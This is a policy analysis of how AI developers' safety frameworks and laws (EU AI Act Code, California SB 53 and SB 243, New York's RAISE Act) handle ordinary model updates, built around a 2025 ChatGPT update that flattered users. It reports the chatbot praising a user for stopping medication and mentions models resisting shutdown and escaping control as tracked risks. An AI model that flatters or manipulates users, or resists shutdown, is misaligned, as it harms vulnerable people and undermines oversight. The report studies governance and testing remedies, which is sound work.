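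The April 2025 case also shows the limits of relying on monitoring. Monitoring worked well when HH failed crudely and publicly, but badly in March, when the people affected were delighted with the chatbot and emailed OpenAI's leaders to say so.

### What triggers a review at other developers

Anthropic and Google DeepMind use different triggers. The latest revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Google published the current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April. The table compares these documents with OpenAI's two.

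| Policy | What triggers a review | Time limit | Fine-tuned versions | Manipulation or sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | A release that might plausibly reach a new capability threshold | Before release | Ordinarily exempt if the original model was below High | Persuasion removed in April 2025; no category for sycophancy |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Release of a covered model, or later grounds to think its risks are no longer acceptable | Before release, then a decision on the report every six months | Lighter tests are optional | Manipulation, mainly through monitoring |
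| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The calendar, or public release of a significantly more capable model | A report every three to six months | No separate rule, but each report covers all publicly deployed models | No threshold for either |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | First release of a new frontier model, or a later version with a material rise in capability that could undermine the case for accepting its risks | Before the first external release | Checks for changes in capability after post-training | Manipulation, as a form of misuse |

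Google's rules come closest to catching an ordinary update automatically. When Google finishes a post-training run, it checks various versions of the model for a material change in capability. Staff look at characteristics such as the model's size and its results on general benchmarks, and may run short versions of the tests for dangerous abilities. They do a full assessment only if the model has become materially more capable in a way that could undermine the reasons for accepting its risks. If Google had trained HH, staff might well have checked it, but they would have been looking for new abilities. An edit to a system prompt, like those that went wrong at xAI in 2025, involves no post-training run, so it wouldn't trigger this check.

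In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a reviewer at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, found it easier to understand when Google reassesses new versions. But the reviewer criticised the framework for relying on internal judgement and for not explaining who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. The second criticism is especially relevant to updates like HH, which launched despite staff doubts.

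Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all the models it has publicly deployed as of a chosen date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to decide whether each update is significant. If it fine-tunes a deployed model without announcing it, the report still covers the new version.

Such a report describes a single date, so it can miss a short-lived update. HH was fully live for about three days. If OpenAI had reported on whatever it was running on one randomly chosen day every six months, the chance of that day falling within those three would have been less than 2 per cent, or about 3 per cent with a report every three months. A periodic report is better suited to detecting gradual change, such as a model becoming slightly more agreeable with each of five updates, provided that someone measures how agreeable the model is.

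From October 2024, Anthropic's previous policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training scale that also counts gains in efficiency) or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Small updates would therefore eventually lead to a new assessment, even if none would have done so alone. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version no longer contains that rule.

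#### Manipulation and other harms

Google's manipulation category is relevant to sycophancy, but it was originally defined around a different problem. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the original definition, which concerned models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. This definition assumes that someone is using the model against someone else, whereas in the April 2025 case the model was flattering its own user.

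Google's research method is closer to what a sycophancy test would need. Google DeepMind (2026) describes experiments that measure people's attitudes, randomly assign them to a model or a comparison without AI, and then measure their attitudes and behaviour again. The researchers study both how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds. A test like this could miss flattery if it recorded only which side people were on, because a sycophantic model leaves them on the same side. It would also need to record how sure they were, since people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were surer of being right after endorsement than after disapproval.

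Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and the automation of research, but not manipulation. The company includes harmful manipulation in its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document for regulators. Anthropic did not mention manipulation among the risks when it launched that document in December 2025, but lists it in a later description of its commitments. OpenAI also includes manipulation in its document for regulators but not in its own framework. This suggests that both companies included manipulation mainly because of legal requirements.

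xAI and Meta also concentrate on extreme harm. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the policies they had in November of that year: xAI's dated from August, and Meta's from July. xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. Grok's sexualised images of real women and children came nowhere near that definition, because they involved neither weapons nor cyberattacks. Meta's list of outcomes is somewhat broader, since it includes widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams.

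### How firm the commitments are

A safety framework that covers an update does little if the company can decide case by case whether to follow it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied every competitor's best practices would have scored 54 per cent, so the low scores don't simply reflect an impossible standard.

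Stelling and colleagues scored how rigorously companies commit to evaluating their models' capabilities, the commitment that matters most for updates. Scores ranged from 64 per cent for Anthropic to zero for Cohere. However, Anthropic's score is for the policy it had before the February 2026 rewrite. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes more about risk but no longer has the rule on accumulated post-training, so the policy might score higher or lower on the same criteria.

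Two other findings bear on harms like sycophancy. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because their frameworks focus on categories chosen in advance. Nine of the twelve scored 10 per cent or less on monitoring for new kinds of risk after deployment. A company with these gaps can follow its framework fully while a problem the framework doesn't cover spreads among its users.

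Stelling and colleagues also criticised phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its word. OpenAI used similar language a few months later when it wrote that it "may" test updated models. Some of this flexibility is sensible because a company can't predict every test it will need. But a regulator or journalist who learned that OpenAI had released an untested update could not show that the company had broken this promise.

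The scores are based on companies' written policies, which can differ from what the companies do. For example, OpenAI tested its August 2026 update for self-harm and emotional reliance, although neither is a tracked category in its Preparedness Framework. A company could also write an excellent policy and ignore it. Because the criteria concern catastrophic risk, a framework could score very well without giving developers any reason to test for flattery.

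### Whether frameworks should cover everyday harm

All three leading developers give similar reasons for the narrow focus. OpenAI argues that a high bar ensures the most severe risks get enough attention, and that its other safety work deals with many lesser harms. Anthropic wants to keep its policy focused on catastrophic risks and handles other concerns through its usage rules and its research on AI's effects on society. Google DeepMind says its framework adds to the company's other safety practices.

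Anthropic's experience supports the worry about attention. It originally had to run comprehensive evaluations every three months, and found that this led its teams to test often at the expense of testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. Anthropic (2026) also admits that it finished one round three days late so that its staff could get more out of the models. It then extended the interval to six months. OpenAI announced at least seven changes to the way its main chat models talk to people between October 2025 and October 2026. If the committee that judges biological risk had to review each of these changes, it would have less time to assess that risk.

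The protections in these frameworks would also do little about sycophancy. When a model has a dangerous capability, developers guard its weights against theft and stop malicious users from getting help. Neither measure would have protected someone whom HH praised for stopping their medication, because that person had legitimate access to the model and wasn't asking for anything forbidden.

Critics respond that the narrow focus leaves the most common harms unreviewed. OpenAI did put HH through several kinds of tests, so the criticism is too strong if taken literally, but it is more convincing when applied to the quality of the review. The Preparedness Framework has published thresholds, requires written reports on covered models and lets employees report violations. A model that reaches High in biology can't launch until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. By contrast, OpenAI launched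 GPT-5.6 Sol despite a worse self-harm score, with no published limit on how bad that score could be.

The defence therefore depends on how well ordinary product safety works, and in April 2025 it worked badly. OpenAI has since added tests of emotional reliance and mental health, which make it more reasonable now to leave these harms out of the Preparedness Framework.

Google's "tracked capability levels", introduced in April 2026, could narrow the disagreement. They cover harm that is significant but not severe, and involve a lighter process than Google's main thresholds. So far Google has set them for weapons and for risks from misaligned models, and it may add others. A similar level for manipulation would let Google respond to harm spread across many people without treating it as seriously as a potential pandemic. That level would have to cover a model's ordinary behaviour as well as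 its capabilities, or an update like HH would still pass.

Google would also have to decide how much harm is significant. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that the company hasn't explained the difference between significant and severe harm even for weapons. The distinction would be harder to make for sycophancy, where Google might have to compare one hospital admission with 10,000 people who didn't apologise to a friend.

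A developer could instead write a separate policy for everyday harm. It could require a sycophancy test whenever the default chatbot's behaviour changes, whether through training or a new system prompt, and publish the score that would stop a launch. The specialists in biology and hacking would have no extra work, and users would know what the company had promised them. The company would lose some freedom to launch a popular update despite a bad score. The good reasons OpenAI and Anthropic have given for keeping their main frameworks narrow don't count against a second policy.

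## Whether the law treats an update as a release

OpenAI wrote its own safety framework and could drop persuasion from it at will, whereas a law is harder to change and carries penalties. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 now regulate the most advanced models both before and after launch. The AI Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025 and SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so neither applied when OpenAI released HH in April 2025. A similar update today could fall under both, depending on the model's size, how much the update changes it and what kind of harm it causes.

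### When Europe requires a new assessment

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines treat a model as the same model whatever its developer does to it after the main pre-training run begins. HH would therefore not have been a new model under European law.

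That doesn't exempt updates, because the Commission also expects developers to assess systemic risks continuously, and more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. Developers can show that they are doing this by following a Code of Practice written by independent experts. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to prove its compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta isn't on the list.

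In that chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out two levels of testing. Under Measure 1.2, companies run lighter evaluations, which can be automated, at "trigger points" that they choose and justify. These might be based on time, training compute or the number of people with access. A company that set a trigger point at every new default version of its chatbot would test an update like HH, but one that set them at each doubling of training compute probably would not.

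In the full assessment, the company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they aren't, adds safeguards and starts again. It must do this before it first puts a model on the market. Under Measure 7.6, it must repeat the process when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for accepting the risks. One example is further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities (roughly, what it can do), propensities (what it tends to do) or affordances (what its tools and setting allow).

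Because the Code mentions "propensities", it fits consumer updates better than the Preparedness Framework, which mostly concerns what a model can do. HH differed from its predecessor mainly in what it tended to do. Measure 7.6 also covers material changes in how a company uses a model or builds it into products, so a system prompt edit could qualify if its effects were large enough, even if the weights stayed the same.

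If the company deliberately makes a material change, it must finish the new assessment and update its report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, before releasing the change. This is the strongest legal requirement to review an update in advance. However, it applies only if the company judges the change to be material, and the company may have to decide that using only the results of its lighter tests.

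The Code also requires the six-monthly report updates that OpenAI's second framework describes for its most capable models. A company can skip an update if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already passed. This exemption applies only if the company expects no materially different way for the model to cause harm, the model scores no higher than the older one on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, and the company knows of no other difference likely to raise the risk materially.

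The older model must have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have completed a full assessment. A company therefore can't compare each update with the last lightly tested one, which limits how far small changes can accumulate. The exemption also spares the company from publishing a summary of its report and from giving outside evaluators access, but the company must still reassess any deliberate change that undermines the original case.

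After release, companies have to monitor their models, including inside their own chatbots. Samwald and colleagues suggest methods such as collecting user feedback and watching social media. A company has 10 days to send the AI Office an initial report after learning that its model directly or indirectly led to someone's death, and 15 days if it led to serious harm to a person's mental or physical health. One victim is enough to require a report, and the company later has to explain which outputs contributed and why the model produced them.

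### Whether flattery counts as a systemic risk

A full assessment would examine sycophancy only if the company had first identified it as a systemic risk. Every signatory has to consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. Part of the definition of manipulation fits a sycophantic chatbot well, since it includes influence that works over many turns and people can't reasonably detect. But the definition also requires "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers. OpenAI wasn't trying to distort anyone's beliefs with HH, and it would be hard to argue that the model was.

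Mental health offers a more promising route. Signatories also have to look for systemic risks beyond the four, using a list of examples that includes public mental health and non-consensual intimate images, the harm that Grok's image tools caused. Emotional dependence on a chatbot would fit under public mental health more easily than flattery about business plans, which mainly threatens people's savings.

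To count as systemic, a risk must significantly affect the European market, be able to spread widely through products built on the model, and be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Risks from a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could meet the first two conditions. The third is harder to meet because weak models can also learn to please users, as Williams and colleagues showed with a small Llama 3 model. A regulator could reply that only an advanced model is fluent and knowledgeable enough to keep someone's trust for months, and that the Code treats a model's number of users as a possible source of systemic risk.

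The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, says the risks developers must address "may include" public mental health. It also describes sycophancy as one way chatbots harm people who turn to them for emotional support. Its view on mental health is a fair reading of the Code, but under that reading a company could still consider mental health and conclude that the risk isn't systemic. OpenAI lists only the four compulsory risks in the framework it wrote to comply with the Code.

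The AI Office can challenge such a conclusion, because companies must describe in their reports how they identified the risks. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Outsiders will find it harder to object, since companies publish only a summary of each report, and only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### California's "substantially modified" models

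SB 53 is less demanding. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency, unlike a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A developer has to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. It can publish the report upon release, and nobody has to approve it.

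The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every frontier developer to include basic facts in the report, such as the release date, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information meets the requirement.

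The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its published framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The company's own test therefore applies unless the state's Attorney General persuades a court to reject it. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology will make yearly recommendations for updating three of the law's definitions, including "frontier model", but "substantially modified" isn't one of them. Anthropic used the same phrase when it proposed a federal law under which developers would update their system cards.

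A developer could reasonably say that a model is substantially modified when its dangerous capabilities increase. Under that test, an update that only made a chatbot much more flattering would not require a new report. A developer could also treat any large change in behaviour as a substantial modification, but that would bring more paperwork and more chances to break the law, with little benefit to the developer.

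However, SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework once it has published one. A company that promised to test every new default model and then skipped one would be breaking the law, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives companies a reason to avoid firm promises, for example by writing that they "may" test an update.

In an early dispute over SB 53, a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by launching GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied, and said the relevant passage of its framework was ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The accusation concerned a newly named model with a high rating for hacking ability, so it doesn't help establish when an ordinary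 update needs a report.

#### Size and catastrophe

SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a series of updates can bring a model under the law. If a developer uses 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 10²⁴ for each update, the fifth update brings the total to 1.01 × 10²⁶ and makes the model a frontier model, even if that update only shortens its answers.

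The assessments cover only catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or the equivalent of murder, assault, extortion or theft. If a chatbot persuaded 5,000 people, one at a time, to stop taking medication they needed, that would be 5,000 separate incidents and wouldn't involve any of these kinds of contribution.

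#### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act will add little for consumer updates. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers the same models as California's law, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. It also cuts the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

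For model updates, the most important difference between the New York and California laws may be who can write the detailed rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the New York Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make and enforce rules. The department could conceivably use that power to clarify when a changed model needs a new disclosure, which would give companies operating in both states a more precise standard than California's.

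### The April 2025 update under these laws

If both regimes had been fully in force in April 2025, their effect on HH would have depended on several separate questions.

| Question | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Was GPT-4o large enough? | Presumed so above 10²⁵ operations | Only above 10²⁶ operations |
| Did HH change it enough? | Yes, if it materially undermined OpenAI's case for accepting the risks | Yes, if it met OpenAI's own test of "substantially modified" |
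| Would the review have covered flattery? | Only if OpenAI had identified a related systemic risk, such as public mental health | No |
| When was the deadline? | Before release | At release |
| Would OpenAI have had to report one death linked to flattery? | Yes, within 10 days of learning of the link | No |

OpenAI hasn't published how much computation it used to train GPT-4o, so the model may have been below the threshold in California's law. If it was above the threshold and OpenAI had treated HH as substantially modified, the company could have published an accurate report on weapons and hacking and launched the update the same day.

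The European result is less certain. If OpenAI had listed only the four compulsory risks, HH's flattery would hardly have affected its case that those risks were acceptable, and the Code would not have required a new assessment. If it had also listed public mental health, it would have needed to measure that risk, probably including how the model answered people with delusions. The Model Behavior team's warning might then have given OpenAI reasonable grounds to reassess HH before launch. The Code also requires a full assessment to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which might have revealed the flattery without a dedicated test.

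European law could also have affected what happened after the rollback. The Code treats a "near miss", in which serious harm could have happened but didn't, as a possible reason for a new assessment. HH's praise for a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication might have counted, even if the user was pretending. A new assessment could have examined GG, the version OpenAI restored, which was also too flattering.

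The AI Office could enforce the rules from 2026 for new models but only from 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission's broad definition treats an updated model as the same model. This brings updates within the law, but a developer that kept updating a model from before August 2025 would presumably also keep the 2027 enforcement date.

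### Laws aimed at everyday harm

Article 5 of the AI Act did apply when OpenAI launched HH. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, such as their age or a disability, in ways that distort their behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. The Future of Life Institute points out that the ban covers a system's effects as well as its purpose, so a company can break it without meaning to.

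The ban would still have been difficult to apply to HH, because HH flattered people in general and a regulator would have had to show that it exploited a vulnerability covered by the law and seriously changed someone's behaviour. The ban applies more easily to a chatbot that learns to recognise users with a mental illness and treats them differently. The ban covers every version of a product, however small the update, but it doesn't specify which tests a company should run before launch.

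California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, so it could well cover a general chatbot like ChatGPT. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring people at risk to crisis services. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

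Operators must have the suicide protocol in place at all times, so an update that broke it could put them in violation immediately. But SB 243 doesn't require operators to test each update, and it doesn't prohibit flattery. HH's praise for stopping medication would probably have fallen outside the protocol. An earlier draft came closer to addressing the incentives behind HH because it would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

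#### Investigations by federal and state officials

In September 2025 the U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and xAI, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. The FTC asked how the companies make money from engagement and how they test for harm before and after launch. The answers could show whether other companies choose between versions as OpenAI did in April 2025.

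The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, without accusing any company of breaking the law. A similar study of social media and video companies took nearly four years, from the orders in December 2020 to the staff report in September 2024. If this one takes as long, the FTC's report will cover chatbot versions that hardly anyone still uses.

State officials have addressed sycophancy more directly. In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other developers about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and warned that these might already violate state laws. They asked the companies to test models for such outputs before release, and to let independent auditors examine unreleased models and publish their findings without the company's approval.

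Those requests come closer to the review that HH needed than SB 53 or SB 243 does, but a letter can't create a legal duty to test. The subpoenas that 42 attorneys general sent OpenAI in June 2026 have more force and could produce the internal messages about HH that OpenAI hasn't published, but they don't establish that OpenAI did anything illegal.

### Lawsuits over deaths and breakdowns

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam. They allege that GPT-4o was a defective product, that OpenAI failed to warn people about its dangers, and that the company rushed safety tests before the model's original launch in 2024. They later alleged that OpenAI had also weakened its instructions to the model about suicide and self-harm in the year before Adam died. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that Adam broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT told him to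 seek help more than 100 times.

Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, 13 days before OpenAI began releasing HH, so that update played no part in his death. OpenAI had already announced GG by the last two weeks of his life. The allegation about weaker instructions also concerns changes to an existing product. A court can consider such changes without deciding whether they were a new release, because product liability depends on the product as the person used it.

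The California judge's decision to let 13 lawsuits against OpenAI proceed together concerned how the courts would handle the cases and didn't settle whether the allegations were true.

An earlier case suggests how courts may treat such claims. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including claims that treated the app as a defective product. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026. The ruling weakens the argument that product liability law can't apply to chatbots at all. But a judge at that stage assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, and the settlement meant no jury tested them.

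### Review before launch or liability afterwards

The EU Code and SB 53 concern rare disasters, for which waiting until someone gets hurt would be unacceptable. Lawsuits and consumer protection cases deal with whatever harm happens, including kinds no regulator had listed. They also cost a company little when an update is harmless, whereas a duty to review every change would apply to thousands of harmless improvements.

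Lawsuits work less well for the harm sycophancy usually does. Someone who falls out with a sister after a chatbot takes their side is unlikely to sue, and the sister may never learn that a chatbot was involved. Even in serious cases, the plaintiff has to show that the chatbot contributed to the harm. If the company changed the model several times during the conversations, the plaintiff may also need the company's records to find out which version produced each answer.

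Of these laws, only Europe's can require a company to complete a full risk assessment of an update before releasing it. Whether that assessment covers flattery depends on how the company has defined its own systemic risks. California can require a report at release, but can't require it to cover flattery. Article 5 and SB 243 set standards that a new version must meet from its first day, but leave the company to decide how to check that it meets them.

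The threat of a lawsuit can still affect a launch, because managers have a reason to take a tester's warning seriously if the company's lawyers expect to explain the update to a jury. The Slack channel on sycophancy that employees described would be valuable evidence for a plaintiff trying to show that OpenAI knew about the problem and launched HH anyway. A company might respond to this threat by testing more and heeding the results. It might instead discourage staff from writing down their doubts, which would make the next warning easier to ignore. The Code limits that temptation for systemic risks, because signatories have to tell the AI Office how they decided to proceed and keep records of their key decisions.

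## Ways of reviewing frequent updates, and what they cost

Other industries also have to check products that keep changing. Spotify, Airbnb and Uber test changes on their users and have rules for stopping the bad ones. Each time makers of medical software change a device, they have to decide whether a regulator must review the new version before patients use it. Chatbot developers could adopt many of these methods, although flattery is harder to measure than an app crash.

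### Behavioural tests that can block a launch

After April 2025, OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch. To do this reliably, a developer needs a test for each harm, a threshold that blocks the launch, and a rule that good A/B results can't override it. A sycophancy test would have closed the measurement gap in the review of HH, and a threshold set in advance would have made the testers' warning harder to overrule. The test would close a scope gap only if the developer also ran it after smaller changes, such as edits to the system prompt.

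The test also has to distinguish real changes from chance variation. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, first compared each model with itself to see how much its results varied by chance. He then trained copies on medical advice, some of it harmful, to see how small a change in behaviour the test could detect. The test reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points in two small models. But combining all the behaviours into a single score would have hidden the change, because only some of them had got worse. A developer therefore needs a separate limit for each behaviour.

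The model's settings can also affect the result. One of Kaplan's models reasons before it answers, and its answers hardly changed when three-quarters of the advice it was trained on was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model behaved steadily worse as the share of harmful advice grew. A developer that tests a chatbot only with reasoning on, then turns reasoning off to save money, could miss such a problem. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore recommends testing an update in the configuration that users will get, including its memory and rules for using tools.

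OpenAI hasn't identified any launch that it stopped because of a behavioural test, so there is no public evidence that such tests have prevented a bad update to ChatGPT.

#### Small losses that add up

Even a good test can miss a gradual decline if the developer compares each update only with the one before. If a model scores 90 on an honesty test and the rule lets each update score up to 2 points lower than the previous version, five updates could lower the score to 80 without breaking the rule.

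| Version | Score | Change from previous version | Change from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | – | – |
| Update 1 | 88 | −2 | −2 |
| Update 2 | 86 | −2 | −4 |
| Update 3 | 84 | −2 | −6 |
| Update 4 | 82 | −2 | −8 |
| Update 5 | 80 | −2 | −10 |

Every update passes, but the model loses 10 points in total. At the rate OpenAI updated GPT-4o, that would take about a year. A rule that instead limited the total loss from the original model to 4 points would stop the third update.

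In *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends this kind of comparison for many medical devices. Manufacturers file a 510(k) to get such a device cleared for sale. The FDA advises them to compare each modified device with the version the agency last cleared, rather than with the previous modification. They should file again once the combined effect of the changes is large enough, even if no single change would have required it.

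A fixed baseline can become too lenient if the model improves. If an update raised the honesty score from 90 to 97, later versions could lose all 7 points without falling below the baseline of 90. The developer could prevent this by raising the baseline after each clear improvement and lowering it only after a full review.

### Guardrail metrics in A/B tests

A developer can also measure harm during the A/B test. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's rule for shipping a change. At least one success metric must improve, the test must show that no guardrail metric has worsened by more than a set margin, no metric can be significantly worse, and the experiment must pass quality checks.

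Spotify also stops teams from leaving out inconvenient guardrails by setting required ones for its whole mobile home screen, where 58 teams ran 520 experiments in 2025. A chatbot company could likewise set required guardrails for every update to its default model. This would help with measurement gaps, and setting the rule before the results arrive would make it harder for managers to explain away bad results.

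However, a guardrail protects users only if it measures something that matters to them. In an example from Schultzberg and colleagues, the success metric is minutes of music played and the guardrail is minutes of podcasts played. A chatbot company that copied this example too literally might protect time spent in voice mode while trying to increase time spent typing. Better guardrails would measure users' regret about following the chatbot's advice, or dangerous answers to people in distress.

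#### False alarms

The more guardrails a company uses, the more often a harmless update will seem to worsen one of them. Suppose there are 20 independent guardrails, and the company tests each at the 5 per cent level. A harmless update has a 95 per cent chance of passing any one test, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Staff who get a false alarm for nearly two-thirds of harmless updates will probably start to ignore alarms. The usual correction is to divide the 5 per cent false-alarm rate among the 20 tests, so that each is allowed 0.25 per cent and the overall rate falls to just below 5 per cent. But a test that had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a harm then has only about a 40 per cent chance, and the company needs roughly twice as many users to get back to 80 per cent.

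Spotify's guardrails also put the burden of proof on the update, which passes only if the data show that any worsening is smaller than the margin. Because an update has to pass every guardrail, adding more doesn't make it easier for a harmful update to get through, but it does make it harder for a harmless one. As Schultzberg and colleagues point out, a harmless update with an 80 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails has less than an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰) of passing them all. To raise that chance to 80 per cent under their simpler rule, Spotify would design each test for about 98 per cent power, which takes more than twice as many users.

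Under a rule like Spotify's, OpenAI would have had to show that any increase in bad responses about self-harm among real users was below a stated limit before launching GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026; seeing no increase would not have been enough.

Airbnb provides the clearest evidence that guardrails stop launches. According to InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021), Airbnb's system flagged about 25 experiments a month, and the company stopped about five of them after the affected teams reviewed the results. These guardrails protected business measures such as revenue. InfoQ doesn't report how many of the five would have caused damage, or what happened after Airbnb allowed the rest to continue. Still, the figures show that a company can regularly stop changes its own teams want to launch.

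### Staged rollout with stopping rules

A staged rollout limits how many people a bad update can reach. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system built at Uber. In its example, 1 per cent of users get a new feature on the first day, then 5, 20, 50 and finally 100 per cent on the following days. Software keeps comparing these users with others who have the old version. If an important measure gets worse, the software alerts the developers, and either they or the software can switch the feature off.

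To test the system, Zhao and colleagues took data from a harmless release and changed one measure by about 5 per cent. Different versions of the system detected the change in at least 97 per cent of trials, after an average of 44 to 58 hours, and gave false alarms in at most 1.5 per cent of trials without a change. They say the system has been useful in practice, but do not name a real release that it stopped.

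On Uber's slowest rollout schedule, only 20 per cent of users would have the new version after 58 hours. OpenAI finished rolling out HH within two days. Had it followed Uber's schedule, roughly 400 million of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would still have had the old version when the alarm was raised.

But an alarm would have gone off only if it tracked a measure that HH made worse. Return visits went up, so HH would have passed every stage if OpenAI had monitored only usage. OpenAI would have needed to monitor the answers themselves, as it did before withdrawing the new o4-mini in June 2025. That withdrawal is the best public evidence of monitoring working at OpenAI, although it came after the bad model had already been released.

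Frequent checking also creates a statistical problem. If staff repeat an ordinary test and stop as soon as it gives the answer they want, they will be wrong more often than the test's nominal error rate. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, simulated updates that changed just enough answers to reach a 2 per cent limit. A test with a nominal 5 per cent error rate wrongly passed 33 per cent of them when repeated after every five samples. A test designed for continuous checking wrongly passed 3.3 per cent.

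Staged rollouts are also too short to reveal harm that develops slowly. Airbnb uses its near-real-time monitoring only during an experiment's first 24 hours. Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues consider this long enough to catch major problems (*How Airbnb safeguards changes in production*). To detect growing dependence on a chatbot, a company could keep a small random group of users on the old version for several months, then survey them and users of the new version.

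### A reviewer who can stop a launch

These warnings don't help if the people responsible for growth can dismiss them. In April 2025, OpenAI's Model Behavior team could object to HH but apparently couldn't stop it. One remedy is to give the power to stop a launch to someone outside the product team whose pay and promotion don't depend on it. This mainly helps when warnings are raised but overruled.

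Few developers promise anything like this, even for catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether twelve companies' safety frameworks made a senior executive responsible for risk, and the median score was zero. Anthropic scored 75 per cent, and no other company scored more than 25 per cent. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and it was often unclear who could veto a decision. They argue that in other high-risk industries, independent oversight helps to stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. Written policies can't show how often such a reviewer prevents a bad launch, and there is no public example of one stopping a consumer chatbot update.

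A reviewer can also be too cautious, because people will blame them for approving a harmful update but may never notice the benefits lost when they delay a good one. And without a suitable test, the reviewer would have as little evidence as the Model Behavior team had. A weaker version would let managers overrule the reviewer if they recorded their reasons and told the board. This would delay fewer launches but also stop fewer bad ones.

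An outside regulator can stop a change to a medical device. If the change requires a new 510(k), the manufacturer can't legally sell the changed device until the FDA clears it.

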